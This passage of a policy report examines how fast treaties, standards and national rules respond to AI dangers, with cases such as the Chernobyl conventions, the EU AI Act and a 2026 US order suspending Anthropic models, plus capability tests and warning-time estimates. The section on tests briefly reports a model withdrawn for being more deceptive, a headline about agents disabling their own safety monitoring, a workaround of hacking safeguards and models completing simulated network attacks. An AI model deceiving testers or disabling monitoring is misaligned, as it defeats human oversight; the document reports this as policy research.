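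States can avoid measuring too, especially with military models. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models, and they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state that suspects cheating request an inspection at short notice. It seems very unlikely that the United States or China would open its military AI laboratories on those terms at present. A trigger that covered only commercial models would still be useful, though it might push some dangerous work into secret programmes.

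Someone must also certify the result. A company that judges its own models has a conflict of interest, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so governments would have to trust one another's findings. China is outside the existing network of institutes, and American pressure interrupted even Britain's access in 2026. The worked clause would be more credible if a rival country ran one of the two tests, but developers would fear for their secrets. Using a simulated grid reduces that risk, because a foreign institute can run the test through an ordinary interface without seeing the model's weights. Tests that need access to a model's inner workings would not have this advantage.

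The last worry is that governments will refuse to act when the trigger fires. A good clause makes inaction harder by applying the rule by default. In ordinary negotiations a government can block a rule by withholding consent, but under such a clause it would have to persuade a panel that the institutes had run the test wrongly. Trade restrictions could add pressure. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that states in good standing restrict trade in AI products with other states, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and can be enforced.

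None of this can stop a great power that is determined to leave, but a treaty can at least delay its exit. Under the four months' notice that Finke suggests for a halt, a government that gave notice on the day of the first test result would stay bound until about day 120, so the temporary limit would apply to its companies for 60 of the planned 180 days. By contrast, no outsider can enforce the promise Amodei made at the stock exchange in November that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, which went further than the company's July policy.

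## How long treaties take

In the power-grid example, an international rule was assumed to take 60 months if governments start from nothing. That is a reasonable guess for an ordinary treaty, but actual treaties have taken from six months to well over a decade, and some never enter into force.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the available averages cover only one stage of treaty-making. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* measures how long regional trade deals took to negotiate. Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992) measures how long the later stage, ratification, took in Europe. KEI, an advocacy group concerned with intellectual property, collected dates for treaties in its field and a selection of others.

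| Source | Agreements | What the clock measures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade deals, 1988–2009 | Announcement of talks to agreement | 28 months |
| Korula | 61 environmental treaties, 1972–1992 | Adoption to entry into force for each of 31 European parties | 4.2 years |
| Spector, cited by Korula | 33 environmental agreements over seven decades | Time to ratify | 5.8 years |
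| KEI | 29 intellectual-property treaties | Agreement to the treaty's first entry into force | 4.1 years (median 3.6) |
| KEI | 21 other treaties | The same | 3.4 years (median 1.9) |

The last mean is too high because KEI's list gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines entered into force. With the correct date, the mean falls to 2.9 years and the median to 1.8.

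Korula measures the time until each country joins, so a government that joins late raises the average, whereas KEI measures only the time until the treaty binds any country. Korula's method suits AI better, since an AI treaty would do little until it bound the United States and China.

Adding 28 months of bargaining to a 22-month wait, KEI's corrected median for ordinary treaties, gives a rough total of 50 months. Using Korula's average instead gives 78 months. The stages come from different treaties, so neither total describes a real case. Both also leave out the time before governments agree to negotiate and the time they need afterwards to pass laws and train inspectors.

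Talks take longer when more countries take part. Moser and Rose's estimates imply that doubling the number of countries lowers the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and that drawing them from more than one region halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner. Moser and Rose were surprised to find that the amount partners already export to each other makes no measurable difference.

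The global trade rounds fit this pattern loosely. The first, among 23 participants in 1947, took six months, or eight by another count that Moser and Rose give. The Uruguay Round of 1986–94 had 123 participants and took 91 months, and the Doha Round was still unfinished after 123 months. But the number of participants is only part of the explanation. The Dillon Round in the early 1960s had fewer participants than the Torquay Round a decade earlier, yet took three times as long. Later rounds also dealt with much more than tariffs.

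In Korula's data, European states took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 years to accept treaties on river and marine pollution. The type of government made less difference than the treaty's subject. Communist and formerly communist countries in Eastern Europe averaged 4.1 years and members of the European Community 4.3, so the lack of a strong parliament did not noticeably speed up acceptance. Spector found that complex agreements took longer to ratify, and that agreements linking environmental questions to business probably did too, because companies organised against them at home.

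*The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, uses a newer dataset that separates signing from ratifying, covering 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. It found that countries with larger delegations were more likely to sign but no more likely to ratify. Elsig and Milewicz attribute this to diplomats wanting a text they helped to write to succeed, while the politicians who decide on ratification have no such attachment. States were also 43% to 45% more likely to ratify treaties on security than on the environment. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty if governments come to regard AI as a security matter, though the security category also includes crime and diplomatic relations.

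### Why the averages mislead

These averages make diplomacy look faster than it is because they leave out failures. Moser and Rose counted only deals that governments had signed. Korula excluded the Law of the Sea convention, which was adopted in 1982 and still not in force ten years later. KEI could give no duration for a 1989 treaty on integrated circuits because it had never taken effect. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests has not taken effect either. Talks on AI could also fail, so these averages may not apply to them.

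The averages can also make diplomacy look slower than it has to be. Korula cites a League of Nations committee that blamed late ratification on complicated administration, crowded parliamentary timetables, the need for new laws and lack of interest. A later study of 81 UN treaties also found that delays were often unrelated to a treaty's content. A government that felt threatened could overcome most of these obstacles.

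The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests how much fear can speed up a treaty. The UN had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999. Within three months of the attacks, the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131, and the convention entered into force in April 2002. This supports having a text ready before a crisis. But Elsig and Milewicz point out that many of the governments that signed in a hurry then took a long time to ratify.

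### The Chernobyl conventions

The best example of a treaty made quickly comes from nuclear safety. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Other governments wanted a rule requiring earlier notice of future accidents.

On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and the other on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them in the last week of September.

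The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. It got that consent on 26 September, the day it opened for signature, and took effect on 27 October after a 30-day wait, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). That was six months after the explosion. The convention now has 136 parties, according to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

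States agreed on the convention quickly, partly because it required so little of them. A state has to report an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, but it does not have to make its reactors safer. The reporting duty was also narrow. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommended extending it to lesser incidents, which would have produced more of the warnings that come before a disaster.

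The drafters also had a head start. The IAEA was nearly thirty years old and already had a board that could call a meeting and a conference that could adopt a text. In 1983 and 1984 it had issued guidelines on emergency assistance and on exchanging information about releases across borders. In the condition R − P ≤ W, the six months therefore correspond to R − P, not R, and nobody knows how long the same treaty would have taken without the earlier work.

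Chernobyl is good evidence that states can agree within months to warn each other about accidents. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is the same kind of agreement. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence that states can agree as quickly on duties that burden them every day, such as a limit on training AI models. A disaster also doesn't guarantee a quick agreement, since states took more than three years after COVID-19 to agree on a pandemic treaty.

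### Arms control

Arms-control treaties are a closer comparison for limits on a technology that governments value. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them for lessons about AI.

| Treaty | Adopted or signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 1967 |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 1991 | 1994 |
| START II (further cuts) | 1993 | Never |
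| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | 1997 | 1999 |
| SORT (US and Russian deployed warheads) | 2002 | 2003 |
| New START (successor to START I) | 2010 | 2011 |

The table starts at the end of negotiations, so it leaves out years of talks. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating START I in 1982, and the treaty took effect twelve years later. The Soviet Union broke up between signature and entry into force. START II failed even though it had only two parties, because when a treaty has few parties, any one of them can block it by refusing.

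New START was much faster. Its negotiators could build on two decades of experience with inspections and definitions, and Finke notes that it copied START I's rules on termination apart from the notice and renewal periods. Later AI treaties could copy from earlier ones in the same way, but the first would have no predecessor.

States do not always obey a treaty that is in force, and the response time R runs until they do. Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, although both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. The convention prohibiting biological weapons has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly made such weapons after joining it. Other states learned of this from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues recount. By the strict definition, the convention's response time had not ended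 when it entered into force.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The first binding treaty on AI has been slow, even though most of its negotiators were on friendly terms. In September 2019, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, set up a committee to study the idea. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the committee published a feasibility study in December 2020 and an outline of possible contents a year later, and a second committee took over in 2022 with instructions to negotiate a treaty.

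The European Union was still working on its AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. ChatGPT appeared about midway through the process, but the text remained applicable because it sets out general principles and names no particular technology, which Hoxtell counts among its strengths.

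Negotiators also settled for those principles in order to reach agreement. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, resisted direct rules for private companies. EU negotiators could accept a looser text because the AI Act would apply in Europe anyway. China did not take part. The convention therefore left unsettled the questions that would be hardest in a treaty on frontier models, even though it took almost five years to adopt.

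Ratification has been no faster. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU took 20 months to ratify after signing, even though it had declared that it would carry out its duties towards private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

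According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states. It then enters into force at the start of the first month after a three-month wait. If four more governments ratified this month, completing the five, that date would be 1 April 2027. That would be seven years and seven months after the first committee, about as long as the Uruguay Round took. The convention would not bind the United States, which has signed but not ratified it. Two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to agree to ratification.

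### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2013, states agreed to discuss them under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they held the first meeting the following spring. The convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit its existing structure. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

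By 2019 states had agreed on principles, including that people must remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. A review conference in December 2021 reaffirmed them but sent the question of a treaty back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others had resisted binding limits, and that the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, warned that technical progress might overtake the discussions. Over the next five years more weapons with autonomous functions reached the battlefield.

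Before the next review conference, in November 2026, the experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block it.

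The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

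Even if all goes well, states will have spent fifteen years reaching a text on autonomous weapons, which they would then have to ratify. These talks began early, but that did not help much, which weakens the case for seeking binding rules before a danger is visible. The main problem was that the powers with the most advanced weapons did not want to be bound, rather than a lack of warning, and more time did not change their minds. Still, the elements already agreed could save a year or more if those governments ever become willing.

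### What shortens the response time

Reducing the number of parties is the best-supported way to save time. Scholefield and colleagues report that some AI proposals favour a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term. Leaving out unwilling states also saves time, but it limits the treaty's reach. The states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated outside the forum that required consensus and had a treaty in force 17 months after adopting it, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A mine ban still protects people in the countries that accept it, whereas a limit on frontier AI would hardly protect them if other states stayed outside it.

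Requiring fewer ratifications seems to matter less. In KEI's list, the UN climate convention got its required 50 in under two years, while an agreement on classifying the pictures in trademarks took twelve years to get five. The Council of Europe's convention also needs only five. A low threshold helped after Chernobyl because three governments were ready to accept the treaty on the day it opened.

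A narrow scope saves time at both stages because there is less to bargain over and fewer companies and ministries have a reason to object. It also limits what a treaty can achieve, as the notification convention shows. If governments start with reporting duties, the later restrictions will probably take much longer.

An existing institution supplies staff, a meeting place and a procedure, and the IAEA used all of these within four weeks of Chernobyl. The Council of Europe had them too, but spent more than two years on studies before it started to negotiate. The convention on conventional weapons also provides an institution, but its rules make delay easy. Speed depends on whether the body can call a meeting quickly and adopt a text over the objections of a few members, although those members don't have to ratify it.

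States can apply a treaty provisionally without waiting for ratifications, and this arrangement sometimes lasts for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The nuclear notification convention also allows this. However, a state can usually stop provisional application just by giving notice, and some constitutions require parliament to approve it first.

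Provisional application could save up to 22 of the 50 months in the lower estimate for an ordinary treaty by removing the wait for ratifications, but governments would still have to negotiate the treaty. The remaining 28 months are ten more than the 18 months of warning in the power-grid example, so governments would need to do at least ten months of the negotiating before the alarm.

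## How long standards and national rules take

The European Union's AI Act gives little support to the common view that standards and national laws are faster than treaties because governments can pass laws without foreign consent and engineers can write standards without diplomats. The Act sets out legal duties in general terms and leaves technical standards to explain how to meet them. Its duties for high-risk AI systems will begin to apply in December 2027, 79 months after the European Commission proposed the law. The rough totals for an ordinary treaty were 50 and 78 months, but they leave out national legislation, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the EU.

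### The AI Act and its missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Two months later, according to the Commission, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards. The Commission made its first formal request for harmonised standards in May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. They adopted it in June 2024. The Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force that August, and its provisions apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027.

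Most duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. Makers of products already covered by their own EU safety rules got another year to meet the duties for the AI in those products.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They were due in August 2025, which would have left companies a year to adapt, but CEN and CENELEC postponed them until 2026. The blog adamleonsmith gives several reasons for the delay. JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, was among the largest and most varied European standards committees in memory, so consensus came slowly, and the standards bodies had limited resources. Standards usually record what competent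 engineers already do, but the Commission also wanted them on subjects with no established practice, so the committee had to work out what good practice was before it could write them.

An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was of limited help. Published in 2023, it describes how an organisation can manage its AI systems, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard.

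The novelty of AI only partly explains why its standards take so long. As adamleonsmith points out, the European cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade, even though cement technology changes slowly.

The original deadline was also unrealistic, which is the main reason CEN and CENELEC were late. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, and its committees choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months. The Commission allowed about 27 months for ten areas at once, and the law was still unfinished for the first 13 of those months. The first standard took about 38 months from the request to publication, close to ISO's usual figure.

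### The shortened procedure

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

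One objection to the shortcut is that it weakens consensus, which gives a standard much of its authority. A consumer group could point out a mistake during the enquiry and still see it published. The mistake would matter because, under the presumption of conformity, public authorities have to prove that a company following the standard does not comply with the law.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* replies that the measure is temporary, that the working groups see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. This addresses concerns about secrecy well. It is less convincing about participation, since the working groups get the drafts only "for information and final comments", and it does not solve the problem of postponed corrections.

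The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider of high-risk AI uses to control, document and check its own work. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its official reference to 14 October. The last stages, from public enquiry to official reference, therefore took less than a year.

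CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything". EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas, and it sets requirements for how a company organises its work, but not for how accurate, robust or secure an AI system has to be.

### The postponement

The EU postponed the deadline while most of the standards were still missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules as reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. It gave stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months and systems inside regulated products 12 more.

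| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | June 2024 | 38 |
| Bans on certain practices apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) |

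The Commission had wanted a kind of trigger that linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a final date in case the standards never came. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around and give nobody on a standards committee a reason to go slowly. But fixed dates can slip too, and these already have. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The second point holds even for those who support the Act's demands, because lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027 if the remaining standards are late again.

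The postponement became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Pala (2026) reported that lawmakers fast-tracked it because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. Lawmakers also used the same law to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). The EU can evidently make a narrow rule in about a year, although the same institutions took more than three years to adopt the Act.

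### The code of practice

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. For these models, the EU used a code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Independent experts began drafting the code at the end of September 2024 and published it in July 2025, a little over nine months later. They missed their deadline by about two months but finished before the duties for these models began to apply in August.

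The code was quicker partly because it has less legal force. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, although the Act's duties still bind it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but the European Union notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and bring no presumption of conformity. The drafters also had an advantage over JTC 21 because the Act was already final when they started and specified what the code had to cover. The nine-month code matters more than EN 18286 for the dangers of frontier models, since the code contains the chapter on severe risks from the most capable models.

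### The American order of June 2026

A government that already has the necessary powers can act within a day. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company decided that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody.

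The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified the order to suspend access. Anthropic had received only spoken evidence of a narrow workaround, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a workaround.

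The department relied on two existing powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department inform a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, said such a letter requires no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In the condition R − P ≤ W, P was very large because Congress had passed the main law eight years before the department needed it.

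On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, add that the department reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed.

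The order worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model.

### What the speed cost

The government did not publish its letter, which became public through Bloomberg four days later. The voluntary framework that followed is also secret. Officials reportedly finished it in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish from public information which models it covers. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the United States can now act quickly on warnings, but others have less evidence with which to judge them.

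Companies could not have predicted the order either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it entirely arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. De Mooy describes how customers such as banks and health systems learned without warning that a supplier could become unavailable for nineteen days, with no defined process for reinstatement. Other developers quickly responded to the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release.

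The legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and the model replies. Within a week, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Secretary about what looked like a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A court might eventually rule against the government, but was unlikely to settle the matter in nineteen days.

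The government's motives are also in question. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner for the Center for American Progress, accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken similar action, but warns that a president could use the same power to reward friends and punish critics. The think tank regularly opposes Trump, but its concern would apply to any president, because a government that publishes no criteria cannot easily show that it applied them fairly. Developers who fear an arbitrary shutdown may also become less willing to look for weaknesses in their models or report the ones they find.

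Few of the critics object to governments having the power to block releases. Anthropic says they should be able to block unsafe ones through a transparent statutory process. De Mooy suggests how such a process might work. Export rules for encryption have long published the key lengths that bring a product under control while keeping the government's assessment methods secret, and AI rules could do the same with capabilities. Reviews would have a deadline, developers would get written reasons and a right to appeal, and a model could go on sale if the government missed the deadline. That last rule would be dangerous if the model was unsafe, unless officials could still invoke an emergency power. Governments can settle nearly all of these rules before an alarm, so the process would add little delay during one.

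### Aviation, recombinant DNA and the flash crash

Congress passed the first federal air safety law in the United States, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926, more than 22 years after the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Accidents were frequent throughout that period, especially in the barnstorming shows of the 1920s, so the danger was clear. But some people distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. It helped that aviation companies eventually asked for regulation, because they thought the public would not buy tickets until flying was safer. Other countries had already agreed on an international convention on air navigation, which they signed in 1919 and which took effect in 1922, four years before the American law passed.

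Biologists moved faster with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The NIH needed no new law because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Because the guidelines relied on grant conditions, they did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

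The third case took five weeks. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading if the Dow Jones index falls by 10%, but the index was down by 9.16% at its lowest point, so trading continued while individual shares fell much further. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule under which the exchanges would pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The rule began as a trial covering the large companies in the S&P 500 index, and the SEC extended it to more shares that September.

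The 9.16% figure is worrying for anyone designing a trigger for AI. The exchanges had agreed in advance on a precise, easily measured threshold, but it missed the event because it applied to the whole market and the trouble was in particular shares. An AI threshold based on average performance across a set of tests could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

The SEC was far slower to improve its monitoring. Within weeks of the crash, it proposed a single record of every order and trade so that investigators could reconstruct such events. Brokers began reporting to that system in 2020, ten years later. Detection can take longer to set up than rules, especially when many companies have to build a system together.

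### What separates fast rules from slow ones

| Rule | Start | End | Time taken | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air safety law | First flight, 1903 | Law passed, 1926 | 22 years 5 months | New law |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, 2021 | Application, 2027 | 6 years 7 months | New law |
| EN 18286 | Request, 2023 | Official reference, 2026 | 3 years 5 months | Law unfinished at the start |
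| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Scientists' letter, 1974 | Guidelines, 1976 | 23 months | Conditions on existing grants |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Drafting begins, 2024 | Publication, 2025 | 9 months | Law already adopted |
| Circuit breakers for single shares | Flash crash, May 2010 | SEC approval, June 2010 | 5 weeks | Existing powers |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Letter, 12 June 2026 | The same day | Less than a day | Existing powers |

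These times are not strictly comparable. The response time R is defined as starting from a recognisable alarm, and the times for the circuit breakers and the DNA guidelines do start from one. The time for aviation is measured from the invention. The time for Fable is measured from the order itself, because nobody has published when officials first became concerned. Seven hand-picked cases also cannot prove much. Still, the differences are so large that better measurement would be unlikely to change the ranking much.

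Existing legal powers seem to matter most. In the three fastest cases the law was already in place, and the NIH could use its control of grants. The two slowest cases had to wait for a legislature.

Having few actors also helps. The Commerce Department dealt with one company and the SEC with a small number of exchanges, whereas JTC 21 had to reconcile experts from industry, universities and civil society across Europe. But a narrow question and an approaching deadline can make up for a large number of participants. The EU's postponement took only eight months, although it needed the agreement of the Parliament and the governments of 27 member states.

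Visible events matter less than people often assume. The flash crash clearly hurried the SEC, but biologists acted on recombinant DNA without any accident, and Americans saw aeroplanes crash for two decades before Congress acted. A shock helps mainly when some authority can respond to it, which supports giving governments emergency powers over AI before a crisis.

How long a rule takes also depends on what it requires. Most of the quick decisions told somebody to stop or wait. Commerce withdrew two models, the SEC paused trading, and Berg's letter halted some experiments almost at once, while the guidelines for doing them safely took two more years. JTC 21 had the harder job of describing how to do something well. If AI follows this pattern, governments will probably be able to halt a dangerous model long before they can say what would make it safe, and a temporary halt may last longer than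 intended.

With 18 months of warning, as in the power-grid example, a government could respond in time using powers it already had, but a new law on the scale of the AI Act would come far too late. The DNA guidelines would have come five months too late, but the scientists' voluntary pause covered the gap. A government's existing powers are limited by its control over companies, but in frontier AI that control can have effects well beyond its borders. The Commerce Department's letter cut off access to Fable and Mythos worldwide. Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, the two governments could restrain much of frontier development under their own laws, without a treaty, although neither would have any assurance that the other was doing the same.

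## How early AI dangers can be detected

The 18 months of warning assumed in the power-grid example now seems optimistic. At the pace AI abilities grew in 2025 and 2026, testers who alert governments when a model has a quarter of a harmful ability would give them about six months' warning. For some dangers, governments may get no warning.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its work on cyberattacks is a good example of how tests can give early warning. AISI gives a model small, self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting security weaknesses and counts how many it completes. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the share of apprentice-level tasks that models completed rose from roughly 10% to 50% in about two years.

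The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. In 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack three times, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports.

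These tests revealed the models' skill before just anyone could misuse it, because both models were available only through the companies that made them. AISI says the jump in ability prompted international warnings to prepare. The best open-weight model AISI had tested for cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, only matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Defenders therefore had some months to use the new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could download an equivalent, although it is hard to tell how many attacks this prevented.

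An earlier case went worse: in late 2025, hackers allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code in cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that AI's capacity to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Testers already knew that models were getting better at hacking, so the main failure was in acting on the warning.

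Test results can also lead a developer to cancel a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reportedly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

Some tests understate what a model can do. AISI limits each of its small tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that models would do better with more. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. But the ranges also make attacks look easier than they are, because the networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access to them.

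A model can also improve after its test. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, doing better than the version AISI had tested before release.

### Turning a trend into a warning time

A single test shows what a model can do now. To estimate how soon a danger will arrive, testers also need to know how fast the relevant ability is growing.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two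 hours. AISI applies the same method to cyberattacks, but requires 80% success.

Suppose that a measured ability doubles every T months and that testers raise the alarm when it reaches level A. After t months it has grown to A × 2^(t/T). It reaches the harmful level H when

A × 2^(t/T) = H, so t = T × log2(H/A).

Here log2(H/A) is the number of doublings between the alarm level and the harmful level. Testers also need some time, D, to measure the ability and report it. Governments lose that time, so the warning they get is

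W = T × log2(H/A) − D.

If the doubling time T is 4 months and the alarm level is a quarter of the harmful level, the two doublings from alarm to harm take 8 months. If D is 2 months, W is 8 − 2 = 6 months.

Testers can get a longer warning by setting the alarm lower, but each halving of the alarm level adds only T months. An 18-month warning, as in the power-grid example, would require an alarm at 1/32 of the harmful level. A 28-month warning, which matches the average time governments needed to negotiate a regional trade deal, would span 7.5 doublings and require an alarm at about 1/181 of the harmful level.

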